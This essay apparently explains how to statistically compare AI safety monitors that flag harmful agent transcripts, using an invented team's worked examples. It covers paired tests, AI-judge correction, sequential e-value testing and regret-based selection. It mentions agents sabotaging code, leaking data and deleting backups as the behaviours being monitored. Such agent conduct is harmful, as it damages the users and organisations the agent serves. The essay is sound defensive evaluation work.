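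Comparing two such monitors requires at least as many transcripts. By the shortcut formula, distinguishing a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 8,000 transcripts if the worse monitor also raises every false alarm that the better one raises, and about 24,000 if the two never raise the same false alarm.

Ordinary traffic can supply these numbers, but at such low rates it isn't safe to assume that all of it is harmless. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, correct alarms could be as common as false ones. Someone has to read the transcripts that set off an alarm to tell the two apart, but not the thousands that didn't.

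### Fewer than 15 cases

Arawjo's package evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 test cases. He based this cutoff loosely on his simulations, where it was hardest at that size to control false positives without losing power. The package also requires at least 15 human labels to correct an AI judge, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

Having the minimum number of cases doesn't make a test useful. The exact McNemar test needs six discordant cases. With 15 cases in total, one monitor would have to be almost 50 percentage points better than the other for an 80% chance of reaching six, even if it caught everything the other did.

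Arawjo gives a more realistic example, in which a student compares eight prompts for sorting support tickets. With 20 tickets, the prompt with the highest score was not the best one 43% of the time, and evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of the samples. With 80 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time, along with about two of the other seven. (Those 80 came from a pool of only 120 tickets that also served as the ground truth, so completely new tickets would probably give less clear results.)

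### Choose more informative cases

A team can label fewer transcripts by leaving out those that every monitor would catch. Suppose half of the harmful transcripts are so easy that A and C catch all of them. Without these, the discordant share rises from 14% to 28% and the gap from 4 to 8 points, so the required number of cases falls from 680 to about 340.

Scores on the harder set don't reflect performance in ordinary use. Monitor A's detection rate would be 76% instead of 88%. If the team knows that half of all transcripts are hard, it can halve the 8-point gap between the monitors to get the correct gap of 4 points. If it doesn't know the share of hard transcripts, it can learn which monitor is better on them, but not how large the gap is in ordinary use.

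Choosing cases because one of the candidates failed on them is much worse. A missed 12 of the 100 transcripts, and B caught 6 of those. On a test set of only A's failures, B would appear 50 points better, although A scored higher on the full set. The selection rule must not depend on which candidate failed, so the team could select by type of attack, or use the failures of an old monitor that isn't a candidate and doesn't resemble one candidate more than another.

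The team can also save labels without biasing the comparison of monitors A and B. They can run both on unlabelled transcripts and label only those on which the monitors disagree, because McNemar's test uses only those transcripts. But most disagreements in ordinary traffic will be false alarms, and the team still won't know either monitor's detection rate.

### Run random candidates several times

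Miller also includes the randomness of a monitor's verdicts in the sample-size formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across cases of the difference between the two candidates' average scores. σ_A² and σ_B² are each candidate's variance between runs on the same case, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per case. More runs shrink the last two terms but not ω².

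In Miller's example, running each of 198 test cases ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures use 1/9 for ω², although his assumptions imply 1/12. With 1/12, the smallest detectable difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, which is as good as testing about 700 cases once. No number of runs would bring it below 5.7 points. The example assumes very erratic candidates, so most teams will gain less from repeated runs, which don't help at all with a probe that always gives the same verdict for the same case.

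### Combine human labels with an AI judge

A team may have a few human labels and an AI judge that can grade any number of further cases. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge's grades for precision and the human labels to correct the judge's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as follows, in slightly different notation:

estimate = λ × (average judge grade on the unlabelled cases) + average of (human grade − λ × judge grade) on the labelled cases

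The weight λ determines how much the judge's grades count. When λ is 0, the estimate is the average of only the human grades. For any λ fixed in advance, the judge's bias cancels out on average, because the estimate adds the judge's grades in one term and subtracts them in another.

Suppose a model has given 80 answers and humans have graded 25 of them. The judge passes 50 of the 55 answers that humans didn't grade (91%). Of the 25 they did grade, the judge passes 22 (88%) and the humans pass 20 (80%), so the judge is too lenient by 8 points. With a weight of 1, the estimated pass rate is 91 − 8 = 83%.

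How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. With the best weight, n human labels among N cases are worth as much as

n × 1/(1 − r²(1 − n/N))

human labels without a judge. For r² = 0.4, 25 labels and 80 cases, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.4 × 0.6875), or about 1.4, so the 25 labels do the work of about 34. With an unlimited supply of judged cases, the factor would be 1.67. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this limit as a rule of thumb, that the number of labels required falls by about r². For r² = 0.4, a plan for 440 labels would shrink to about 260.

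In a paired comparison, r has to be the correlation between the human's and the judge's *differences* in score between the two candidates. A judge that reliably tells good answers from terrible ones can still be poor at telling two good answers apart. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using.

The method can also do worse than using human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports two such cases for the original version, which set the weight to 1. With a weak prediction model, it needed 40 labels to detect an effect that ordinary statistics detected with 35. With too few unlabelled cases, it needed 869 labels instead of 652. Later versions estimate the best weight from the data, but a handful of labels may not be enough for that. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that PPI sometimes did worse than ordinary methods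 when labels were very scarce, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that even the version with a tuned weight can lose precision and give intervals that contain the true value too rarely.

The human-labelled cases must also be a random sample that nobody has used to improve the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI assumes earlier results don't influence which cases get a label, although some newer methods allow this. A team that labels only the cases on which its monitors disagree therefore can't use the standard formula.

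### High agreement doesn't make a judge's scores safe to test

Many researchers skip the correction and instead check that the judge agrees well with humans on a small sample, then run ordinary significance tests on its scores for all the cases. Arawjo simulated this with biased judges and found many false positives, where a test detects a difference that doesn't exist. For grades from 1 to 5, the problem was worst when the usual measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect, and it disappeared only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but about 37% of tests still gave a false positive with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. These rates depend on how biased the simulated judge is, so they aren't estimates for judges in general.

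A judge can agree with humans on most cases and still slightly favour one candidate, for instance because its answers are longer. A significance test can't separate this bias from a real difference, and judging more cases makes the false result look more certain. High agreement with humans probably makes this problem worse, because a more consistent judge adds less of the noise that would otherwise hide a small bias.

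Arawjo demonstrates the danger on 860 real student essays about four topics. Six AI judges graded the essays, and their averaged grades agreed substantially with human grades on 120 of them, 30 per topic (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The judges' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but grades from trained raters, who had graded all 860 essays, did not (p = 0.47). Using PPI with the 120 human-graded essays gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of essays for human grading, and the PPI test was significant in 5% of them, about the rate expected from a test at the 5% level when there is no difference.

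## Add test cases in stages without inflating error

Monitor D trails A by 9 points, with a p-value of 0.064. If a team keeps labeling another 100 transcripts and testing again until the p-value drops below 0.05, each test adds another chance of a false claim. If A and D were equally good and the team tested after every 100 transcripts up to 500, it would wrongly claim a difference 14% of the time instead of 5%. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, takes this figure from a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues. The rate rises to 37% with 100 tests and 53% with 1,000.

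Five independent tests would give a false positive rate of 23%. The rate is lower here because each test reuses all the earlier transcripts. But it keeps rising with each new test, so a team that kept testing would eventually find a significant difference between two equally good monitors.

Comparing more candidates inflates error further. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and recomputed their rank intervals 200 times as results came in. The intervals had a nominal error level of 5%, but at least one was wrong in 30% to 51% of runs.

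### Plan the looks in advance

In a group-sequential design, the team decides beforehand how many times it will look at the results and uses a threshold stricter than 5% at each look, so that the overall chance of a false claim stays at 5%. The Pocock design uses the same threshold every time. For ten looks, that threshold is a p-value of about 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The O'Brien-Fleming design starts with a very strict threshold and ends with one close to that of an ordinary test.

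Suppose the team wants to detect a 5-point difference between two monitors that disagree on 14% of transcripts. A single test would take about 440 harmful transcripts. The team instead plans to test three times, at 150, 300 and 450 transcripts. The table shows the p-value the team needs at each test and roughly how many more transcripts the better monitor must have caught.

| Transcripts so far | O'Brien-Fleming p-value | Lead needed | Pocock p-value | Lead needed |
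|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.0005 | 16 | 0.022 | 11 |
| 300 | 0.014 | 16 | 0.022 | 15 |
| 450 | 0.045 | 16 | 0.022 | 19 |

With O'Brien-Fleming, the required lead is the same number of transcripts at every look. If the true difference is 5 points, this design has an 80% chance of detecting it. It stops by the second look about 45% of the time and uses about 380 transcripts on average. Pocock stops at the first look more often, but its maximum sample size must be about 510 transcripts to reach the same power.

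If the two monitors perform equally well, both designs nearly always continue to the end. The team can add a futility rule, which stops the test when a significant result has become very unlikely. Suppose the monitors are tied after 300 transcripts. Even if one were truly 5 points better, it would have only about a 3% chance of gaining the 16-transcript lead it needs in the last 150 transcripts.

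The team doesn't have to look at the results exactly on schedule. An alpha-spending function specifies how much of the 5% error rate the team may use by each point in data collection, and software recalculates the thresholds if a look comes late. This works only if the results so far don't influence the timing. A team that compares all ten pairs of monitors also has to correct for the number of comparisons, for instance by spreading 0.5% instead of 5% over the looks for each pair.

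The hypothetical team can't adopt such a schedule retroactively, because its plan already used the full 5% error allowance on the first 100 transcripts. It can still use those transcripts to choose which monitors to compare further, and then base its new claims only on new transcripts.

### Bet against the null hypothesis

With e-values, a team can check the results after every test case without scheduling the checks in advance. An e-value is calculated from the data, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, because a higher chance would make its expected value greater than 1.

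One way to construct e-values is to imagine a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. To test whether A is better than D, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on A before each transcript:

- If only A catches the transcript, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ.
- If only D catches it, the wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ.
- If both catch it or both miss it, the wealth stays the same.

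If the monitors are equally good, gains and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. If D is better, the average is below 1. The gambler therefore can't expect to make money unless A is better. By Ville's inequality, if A is not better, the chance of the wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the team can thus check after every transcript and claim that A is better as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Statisticians call the running wealth an e-process, meaning it is a valid e-value whenever the team stops.

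The next table follows a short run of discordant cases with λ = 0.5.

| Discordant case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught only by | A | A | D | A | A | A | D | A |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 2.85 |

For the 14 and 5 discordant cases of A and D, the wealth ends at 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁵ = 9.1, whatever order the cases come in. This is well short of 20, and even the best fixed stake in hindsight (47%) would give only 9.2. A single one-sided exact test on the same cases would have been significant (p = 0.032). For A against E, the wealth reaches 468.

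These tests are one-sided. To test for a difference in either direction, the team runs a second bet on D. Two bets at 5% each have a combined error rate of up to 10%, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out, so the team raises the threshold to 40.

A stake of 50% suits a monitor that wins three quarters of the discordant cases. With that stake, the wealth equals the likelihood ratio between a three-quarters win rate and a fair coin. This makes the test a version of the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains this connection for likelihood ratios in general. A large stake loses money when the gap is smaller. Since the gap is unknown, Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. Averaging lowers the result for A against E from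 468 to 104, but it protects against a badly chosen stake.

Being able to look at any time reduces power. For a 5-point difference and 14% discordant cases, a rough calculation suggests that betting needs about 600 transcripts for an 80% chance of reaching the two-sided threshold, even with the ideal stake. The single test needs 440, and the three-look O'Brien-Fleming design needs 450. A team that can commit to a few looks is therefore better off with the group-sequential design. Betting makes more sense when cases arrive continuously and nobody knows how many there will be.

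### Intervals that stay valid after every case

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test case, that with, say, 95% probability *all* contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has this probability only at one sample size chosen in advance. A team can construct a confidence sequence by running a separate bet against every possible value of the difference and keeping the values for which the wealth has never reached 20. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses this approach for the accuracy of a single model.

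These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a version that stays less than twice as wide as the textbook interval over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies software that runs AI agents, switching to the wider interval raised the upper bound on an error rate from 6.6% to 19.2%. A's lead over D is 9 ± 8.4 points, so much less widening than that would make the interval include zero.

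Even with large samples, this method can fail to confirm differences that look clear on an ordinary test. When Kotawala used it to compare neighbouring models on a leaderboard, five of nine pairs remained unresolved, including one with a gap of 1.88 points and an ordinary p-value of 0.00006.

Much of the extra width comes from guarding against errors at arbitrarily large sample sizes that a small team will never reach. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) therefore proposes narrower intervals that are valid only up to a maximum sample size. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) applies a similar idea to comparing robot controllers. Its test is designed for a known maximum number of trials and was less conservative than tests without a maximum because it used more of the permitted error rate.

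Khosravi and Huo report a much smaller loss of statistical power. At a planned look halfway through a benchmark, their method confirmed about as many differences as the strongest fixed-sample procedure. But they treat the benchmark as the whole population of interest, so no uncertainty remains once every item has been scored. A team that wants to predict performance on future attacks doesn't have this advantage.

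### Sequential model confidence sets

The ordinary model confidence set contains all the best candidates with a stated probability at one fixed sample size, and its standard theory is for large samples. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that, with the stated probability, contains all the best candidates at every sample size simultaneously, including very small ones. A team can therefore update the set after each test case and stop whenever the set is small enough.

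The procedure uses the same bets:

1. For each candidate, bet that each of its rivals is better, and average the wealth over the rivals.
2. Correct for testing several candidates. To do this, take the average wealth over every group of candidates that includes the one in question, and use the lowest of these averages.
3. Drop the candidate when the corrected figure reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a 90% set.

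After the 100 transcripts, the average wealth against E is 170 with a stake of 50%, and the correction reduces it to 35. E goes and the other four monitors stay, as in the hand-worked set. With a stake of 25%, which Arnold and colleagues use as a default, the corrected figure is 5.2 and all five would stay. The team has to choose the stake before it sees the results, so it could easily have chosen 25% and ended up with the less informative set of five.

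Arnold and colleagues tested their sequential method on 49 simulated forecasters over 1,000 observations. In 1,000 runs, the 90% set never excluded the best forecaster, and it ended with 8.4 members on average. When they recomputed the ordinary model confidence set over time, it was generally smaller but kept the best forecaster in only about 80% of runs. The sequential method is thus quite conservative, while the ordinary one falls short of its stated confidence level if a team keeps checking it.

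The best candidate can also change over time. The bets above assume that a superior candidate is, on average, at least as good as its rivals on every case. This is reasonable when the monitors are fixed and the transcripts are randomly ordered. For candidates that evolve, Arnold and colleagues offer a version that tracks the best average performance so far and can readmit a candidate. On forecasts of wind gusts at German weather stations, some methods left the set for long periods and returned after the underlying weather model was updated.

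### Spend more runs on the closest contenders

So far, every candidate has run on every case. Best-arm identification instead decides, as results come in, which candidates to test next. (The name comes from slot machines, whose levers are called arms.) Successive elimination is one of the simplest methods:

1. Run all remaining candidates on a new batch of cases.
2. Update a confidence sequence for each difference between two candidates, with a correction for the number of pairs.
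3. Drop every candidate that is clearly worse than another.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains or the budget runs out.

Eliminating a candidate takes a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is its gap to the best. Weak candidates therefore go early, and most of the cost comes from the closest rival. If the team could drop each monitor at exactly the sample size calculated earlier (60 cases for E, 180 for D, 680 for C and 2,750 for B), it would need 6,420 monitor runs instead of 13,750. (Repeated looks would raise all of these numbers.)

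Sequential halving, also called successive halving, works with a fixed budget. It tests all candidates on a few cases, drops the worse half, tests the rest on more cases, and continues until one is left. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses it to choose among programs that control AI agents. Over four rounds, the candidates still being tested complete a total of 30, 60, 120 and then 300 items each, and the number kept after each round is 30, 15, 8 and then 1. Starting with 60 candidates, this would take 5,040 runs, compared with 18,000 if every candidate were tested on all 300 items.

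Halving always returns a winner, but it doesn't show that the winner is significantly better than the others. Early rankings can also be wrong. Even if the table of the five monitors were exactly right, D would be ahead of A after 30 transcripts about one time in twelve.

### When early elimination saves money

Dropping candidates early is useful when each run is expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites costs of up to $2,829 to evaluate one AI agent on a single benchmark and about $40,000 to compare nine models on nine benchmarks. It is also useful when people have to review each candidate's output separately. For example, if reviewers read the explanations that several AI judges write for their grades, dropping a judge reduces the reading.

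The invented team gains much less, because each transcript needs only one label for all five monitors, and running a monitor costs very little compared with an expert's time. Separating A from B takes 2,750 labelled transcripts whether or not C, D and E run on them. The team may as well keep every monitor running, because the extra results might show that an early elimination was a mistake.

When labels are the main cost, the team can save more by labelling only cases where the monitors disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this into a staged test of whether a new model is worse than the one it replaces. The method labels a sample of the disagreements and tracks the difference between the models with a confidence sequence. It stops when the new model is clearly worse, or when any drop in performance is clearly smaller than a chosen margin. If the models disagree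 less often than that margin, the team doesn't need any labels.

In replays of model updates that needed labels, the method used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic at random. In theory, the number of labels falls in proportion to the disagreement rate, so comparing two monitors that disagree on 14% of cases would need about a seventh as many. The guarantee applies to yes-or-no verdicts and similar losses, but not to grades from an AI judge, which can differ even when two answers are equally good.

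### Savings in recent language-model evaluations

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a Pocock design to 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when the interval for a model's score reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. Stopping when further cases barely improved the precision saved 44% and widened the margin by only 0.13 points. These savings were possible because the leaderboard combines 31 benchmarks and has far more items than most questions require. For a monitor with a detection rate of 85%, a margin of ±2.5 points requires almost 800 harmful transcripts, even when analysing the data only once. The paper also didn't correct its comparisons for the number of pairs.

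Tolochinsky and colleagues' method used up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard best-arm method to reach the same 95% chance of finding the best model. It predicts a model's missing scores from earlier models' results, then corrects the bias in these predictions using the scores the model actually got. It therefore needs a benchmark with results from many earlier models, which a new safety test set usually lacks.

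*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) reports that its method found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest competing method, depending on the dataset. Like the 46%, these figures come from datasets where the best model was already known. They measure how soon a method tends to identify the best model, but a team with a new test set also needs a valid rule for deciding when to stop labeling.

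Choosing cases adaptively can backfire. Hsu and Shekhar found that picking questions at random sometimes narrowed the interval faster than choosing those that seemed most informative. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) repeatedly asked two AI judges to grade the same answers. Concentrating on uncertain answers saved 81% to 88% of the calls under one statistical model, but under another, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 13% to 23% of the time. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that the savings from sequential testing depend on how difficult the comparison is, so teams with nearly equal candidates can expect to save the least.

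### Signs that a staged test has gone wrong

The clearest sign of inflated error is that the team stopped the test when its favourite was ahead, without using a threshold set in the plan. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a team that prefers A checks the scores after every 50 transcripts, up to 500. A will be ahead at one or more of these checks about 80% of the time. Readers should be suspicious of a final sample size that differs from the plan, such as 150 transcripts instead of 500, unless the report states the stopping rule and gives the result of every check.

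The second stage may also contain different kinds of cases from the first. If the first 100 transcripts show agents sabotaging code and the next 100 show them leaking data, the combined result depends on how many of each the team collected. A sudden change in the detection rates or the share of discordant cases suggests that the mix has changed. The team can best prevent this by collecting the transcripts first, shuffling them, and labeling them in the shuffled order. Variants of the same attack should stay together and count as one bet, because the gambler's odds are no longer fair if the outcome on one variant helps predict the outcome on the next.

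Retuning a monitor between stages also invalidates the test, because a monitor with a new prompt is a new candidate. The retuned monitor has to start from a wealth of 1 on transcripts its developer hasn't seen. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee similarly requires a fixed list of models from the start. A team may stop testing a model at any time based on the scores so far, but it can't bring that model back later.

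## Choose one candidate from those that remain

Monitors A, B, C and D are all still in the surviving set, but the team has to deploy one. Their place in the set doesn't justify treating them as equally good and choosing the cheapest, even though no test has separated them.

### Showing that two candidates are equivalent

A non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality. A leads B by 2 points, so a true lead of 4 points fits the data as well as a true lead of zero.

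Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes a case where researchers overlooked this. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Cao and colleagues tested the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir on severely ill patients in China. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients given the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 given only standard care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. Cao and colleagues concluded that they had observed no benefit, and US treatment guidelines later described the findings as negative. Manski argues that a clinician could reasonably have read them as suggestive evidence that the drugs helped.

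To show that B is good enough, the team needs a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that B is worse than A by at least a chosen margin, and B passes only if the data reject this. The natural margin is 5 points, which the team wrote down as the smallest difference that matters. B trails by 2 points with a standard error of 3.7, so the one-sided 95% bound on its deficit is 2 + 1.645 × 3.7, or about 8 points. This exceeds the margin, so B fails the test (p = 0.21).

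An equivalence test must also rule out that B is *better* by the margin or more. It consists of two one-sided tests, and two candidates pass at the 5% level if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin. For B, this interval runs from 8 points behind to 4 points ahead.

B was unlikely to pass with only 100 transcripts. With 14 discordant cases, even a tie would have left the bound at 6 points behind A, so B would have had to beat A by two transcripts to be declared no worse. If the two monitors are truly equal, the team needs about 350 harmful transcripts for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority and about 480 for equivalence. If B is truly 2 points worse, the team needs about 960 for the same chance of showing non-inferiority.

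In a large sample, B can be both significantly worse and non-inferior. With 5,000 transcripts and the same 2-point gap, the interval would run from 1 to 3 points behind, which excludes zero but stays well inside the margin. The plan also has to set the margin. If each new monitor only has to come within 5 points of the previous one, the second replacement could be up to 10 points worse than the original, so the team should keep comparing each new monitor with the original.

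### Keep the current monitor until a rival is significantly better

Suppose B is already in use. Under the conventional rule, the team keeps B because A's lead isn't significant. This rule makes a wrong switch rare, but with 100 transcripts the team will usually miss a small improvement.

Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, objects that the rule does not account for how much harm each mistake does. In his invented example, the existing cancer treatment gives patients one year to live on average, and a new treatment gives them either four months or five years, but nobody knows which. A conventional trial has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The expected loss is less than two weeks (0.05 × 8 months) if the new treatment is worse, and almost ten months (0.20 × 4 years) if it is better. Swapping the two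 error rates would reduce the larger loss to about two and a half months.

These losses are examples of expected regret. Regret is the true performance of the best candidate minus that of the candidate chosen. With two candidates, expected regret is the chance of choosing the worse one multiplied by the difference in their true performance.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that the usual one-sided 5% test minimises the worst expected loss only if each point lost by wrongly switching counts 102 times as much as a point lost by wrongly staying. If it counts three times as much, the matching test has a level of 34%. A's lead over B has a one-sided p-value of about 0.30, so even a team with that three-to-one weighting would switch to A.

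But Tetenov also gives the best defence of the conventional rule. A regulator who approves drugs deals with companies that may know their product is useless and still profit from its approval. A strict test deters them from submitting it if the chance of approving a useless product is below the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. The same reasoning applies to a team that buys monitors. If a vendor spends $10,000 on entering the comparison and would earn $200,000 from the contract, it loses money on average by submitting a monitor it knows is no better than the current one, as long as the chance that such a monitor passes is below 5%. The reasoning doesn't apply to a team that is comparing its own monitors and has nothing to gain from a bad one.

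### Take the highest score

If the team can't delay its choice, it can take the candidate that scored highest, however small the margin. Tetenov traces this advice to Herbert Simon in 1945. In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019), Manski argues more generally that decision theory should replace hypothesis tests when a study's purpose is to choose.

The modern argument for choosing the top scorer uses minimax regret. A decision rule's expected regret depends on the true gap between the candidates, and the minimax-regret rule is the one whose largest expected regret across all possible gaps is smallest. The table shows this calculation for A and B, assuming that A is truly better, B is in use, and the standard error is 3.7 points.

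| True lead of A, in points | Expected regret, top score | Expected regret, one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Choosing the monitor with the top score loses at most about 0.6 points on average, because a wrong choice matters little when the gap is small and is rare when the gap is large. Using the test can lose 3.1 points, because it often means keeping B even when A is clearly better. If B were the better monitor, the test would do better than the top score, but by at most 0.6 points. Manski reports a similar difference for medical trials with 145 patients per treatment, where the largest expected regret was 1 point for the top score and 5 points for the test.

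*How Much to Experiment?* (2026) proves that when the estimated difference between two candidates follows a normal distribution, no rule has a smaller worst-case expected regret than choosing the one with the higher score. The proof uses a case in which each candidate is equally likely to be ahead by the same amount. Choosing the higher score is the best rule in that case, and its expected regret is the same whichever candidate is truly ahead.

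The result is less secure in very small samples. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) finds that the top-score rule is close to the minimax-regret rule in many cases but differs considerably from it for some small samples and study designs. For more than two candidates, Manski gives only an upper bound on the top-score rule's expected regret, √(ln k / n) for k candidates with n separate cases each. With five monitors and 100 cases each, the bound is 12.7 points, which is too loose to be very useful.

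Choosing well takes far fewer cases than proving that the choice was right. Manski and Tetenov re-examined a melanoma trial of 1,939 patients. Its designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which implies an acceptable regret, or expected loss from choosing the worse treatment, of 0.85 points. Under a simple measure of patient welfare that included one side effect, 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit.

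The invented team's planning figure of 440 transcripts similarly accepted a 20% chance of missing a 5-point difference, or 1 point of regret. With two monitors that disagree on 14% of transcripts, the top score stays within that limit from about 40 transcripts on. (This uses a normal approximation, which is rough when only about six cases are discordant.)

### Take the simplest candidate within one standard error

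The one-standard-error rule is to choose the simplest or cheapest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. Breiman and colleagues popularized it in a 1984 book on decision trees, where they used it to choose how far to prune a tree. Trees of many sizes often had nearly the same estimated error, and the smallest was the easiest to understand.

A's standard error is 3.2 points, so every monitor that caught at least 84.8% qualifies under the rule. B caught 86% and qualifies, while C caught 84% and narrowly misses. The paired standard errors, which suit the comparison better, give the same result. If B is cheaper than A, the rule is to choose B.

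The rule's tolerance depends on the sample size, not on how much loss in detection the team can accept. With the same detection rates on only 25 transcripts, A's standard error would be 6.5 points and C would qualify too. With 2,500, it would be 0.65 points and only A would qualify, even if B cost a tenth as much. A non-inferiority margin avoids this problem because the team sets it according to the stakes, but candidates will seldom meet it when the sample is small.

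### Minimise the expected loss

A Bayesian team combines the data with a prior and chooses the candidate with the lowest expected regret. With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally likely, the team's updated belief about A's true lead is roughly normal, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

B then has a 0.30 probability of being truly better, by an average of 2.4 points if so. Choosing A therefore has an expected regret of 0.30 × 2.4, or 0.7 points. A has a 0.70 probability of being better, by an average of 3.8 points if so, and choosing B has an expected regret of 0.70 × 3.8, or 2.7 points. The difference between the two regrets equals A's 2-point lead. With a flat prior, this difference always equals the lead, so minimizing expected regret leads to the same choice as the top-score rule.

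A more informed prior can change the result. The table adds two examples. In one, the team knows from experience that differences between monitors like these are usually small, with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the other, B led A by 3 points in an earlier test, with a standard error of 3 points.

| Prior | Probability that B is better | Expected regret of A | Expected regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
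| Flat | 0.30 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Similar monitors | 0.37 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Earlier test favoured B | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Manski doesn't object to this method when the prior has a credible basis, but he thinks researchers often lack one. An earlier test on comparable attacks is a credible basis, unlike a developer's confidence in their own monitor.

When the data barely separate two monitors, the choice can depend on a small difference in cost. The team expects 200 harmful transcripts a year, so with a flat prior A should catch about four more than B. If A costs $30,000 a year more to run, it is worth the money only if catching one more transcript is worth more than $7,500. With the prior for similar monitors, A's expected lead shrinks to 0.8 percentage points, or 1.6 transcripts a year, and the break-even value rises to about $19,000.

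*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) argues that judging a rule by its average regret makes the choice too sensitive to sampling error, since one or two cases can switch it entirely from one option to the other. It instead minimises the average of the *squared* regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. The resulting rule splits people between the options according to the strength of the evidence. With the flat prior, the team would send about 85% of its traffic to A and 15% to B. This limits the damage if A turns out to be much worse, but the team has to maintain two monitors.

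### Good reasons to depart from the top score

The hypothetical team isn't using any of the five monitors yet, and all five cost about the same, so it chooses A. Other teams may have reasons to choose differently, and can usually express them in the same units as the score.

Switching monitors takes effort once, while a better monitor helps every year. If replacing B with A takes as much effort as ten extra catches are worth, and A is expected to catch four more a year than B, the switch breaks even after two and a half years.

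**Severe failures** can disappear in an average. B caught six transcripts that A missed, and A caught eight that B missed. Suppose three of the six show an agent deleting a company's backups, while all eight of the others are minor. If a severe miss counts twice as much as a minor one, A's unique misses total 9 and B's total 8, so B is the better choice. Manski makes the same point about warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause major bleeding. Trials have treated strokes as the main outcome and bleeding as secondary, although both matter to the patient. He recommends weighting every combination of the two outcomes by how bad it is. The plan should also specify which categories count as severe. Even then, three severe cases are very few. If the two monitors were equally good, all three cases would favour the same one a quarter of the time.

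**New attacks** may differ from those in the test set. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) checks for this by testing monitors on two jailbreak methods, using data kept out of training. It sets thresholds on 89 responses, then reports the detection rate and actual false alarm rate at those thresholds on 829 others. Only 51 of the 89 are safe, so one false alarm is a rate of about 2%, which is too coarse for setting a threshold at the paper's 1% target. A team can weight such results by how common it expects new attacks to be. If one attack in five is new and A is 2 points better on the rest, B is the better choice if it leads by more than 8 points on the new ones.

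### When an earlier alarm is worth a lower detection rate

Speed matters most for monitors that can stop an answer while a model is still writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple monitor, CRC Monitor, with a more complex one, e-valuator. Both receive a safety score from another model after each step of an answer or each turn of a conversation. CRC Monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed threshold. E-valuator uses a separately trained statistical model for each step to turn the whole series of scores into an e-process, which is like the gambler's wealth in sequential testing.

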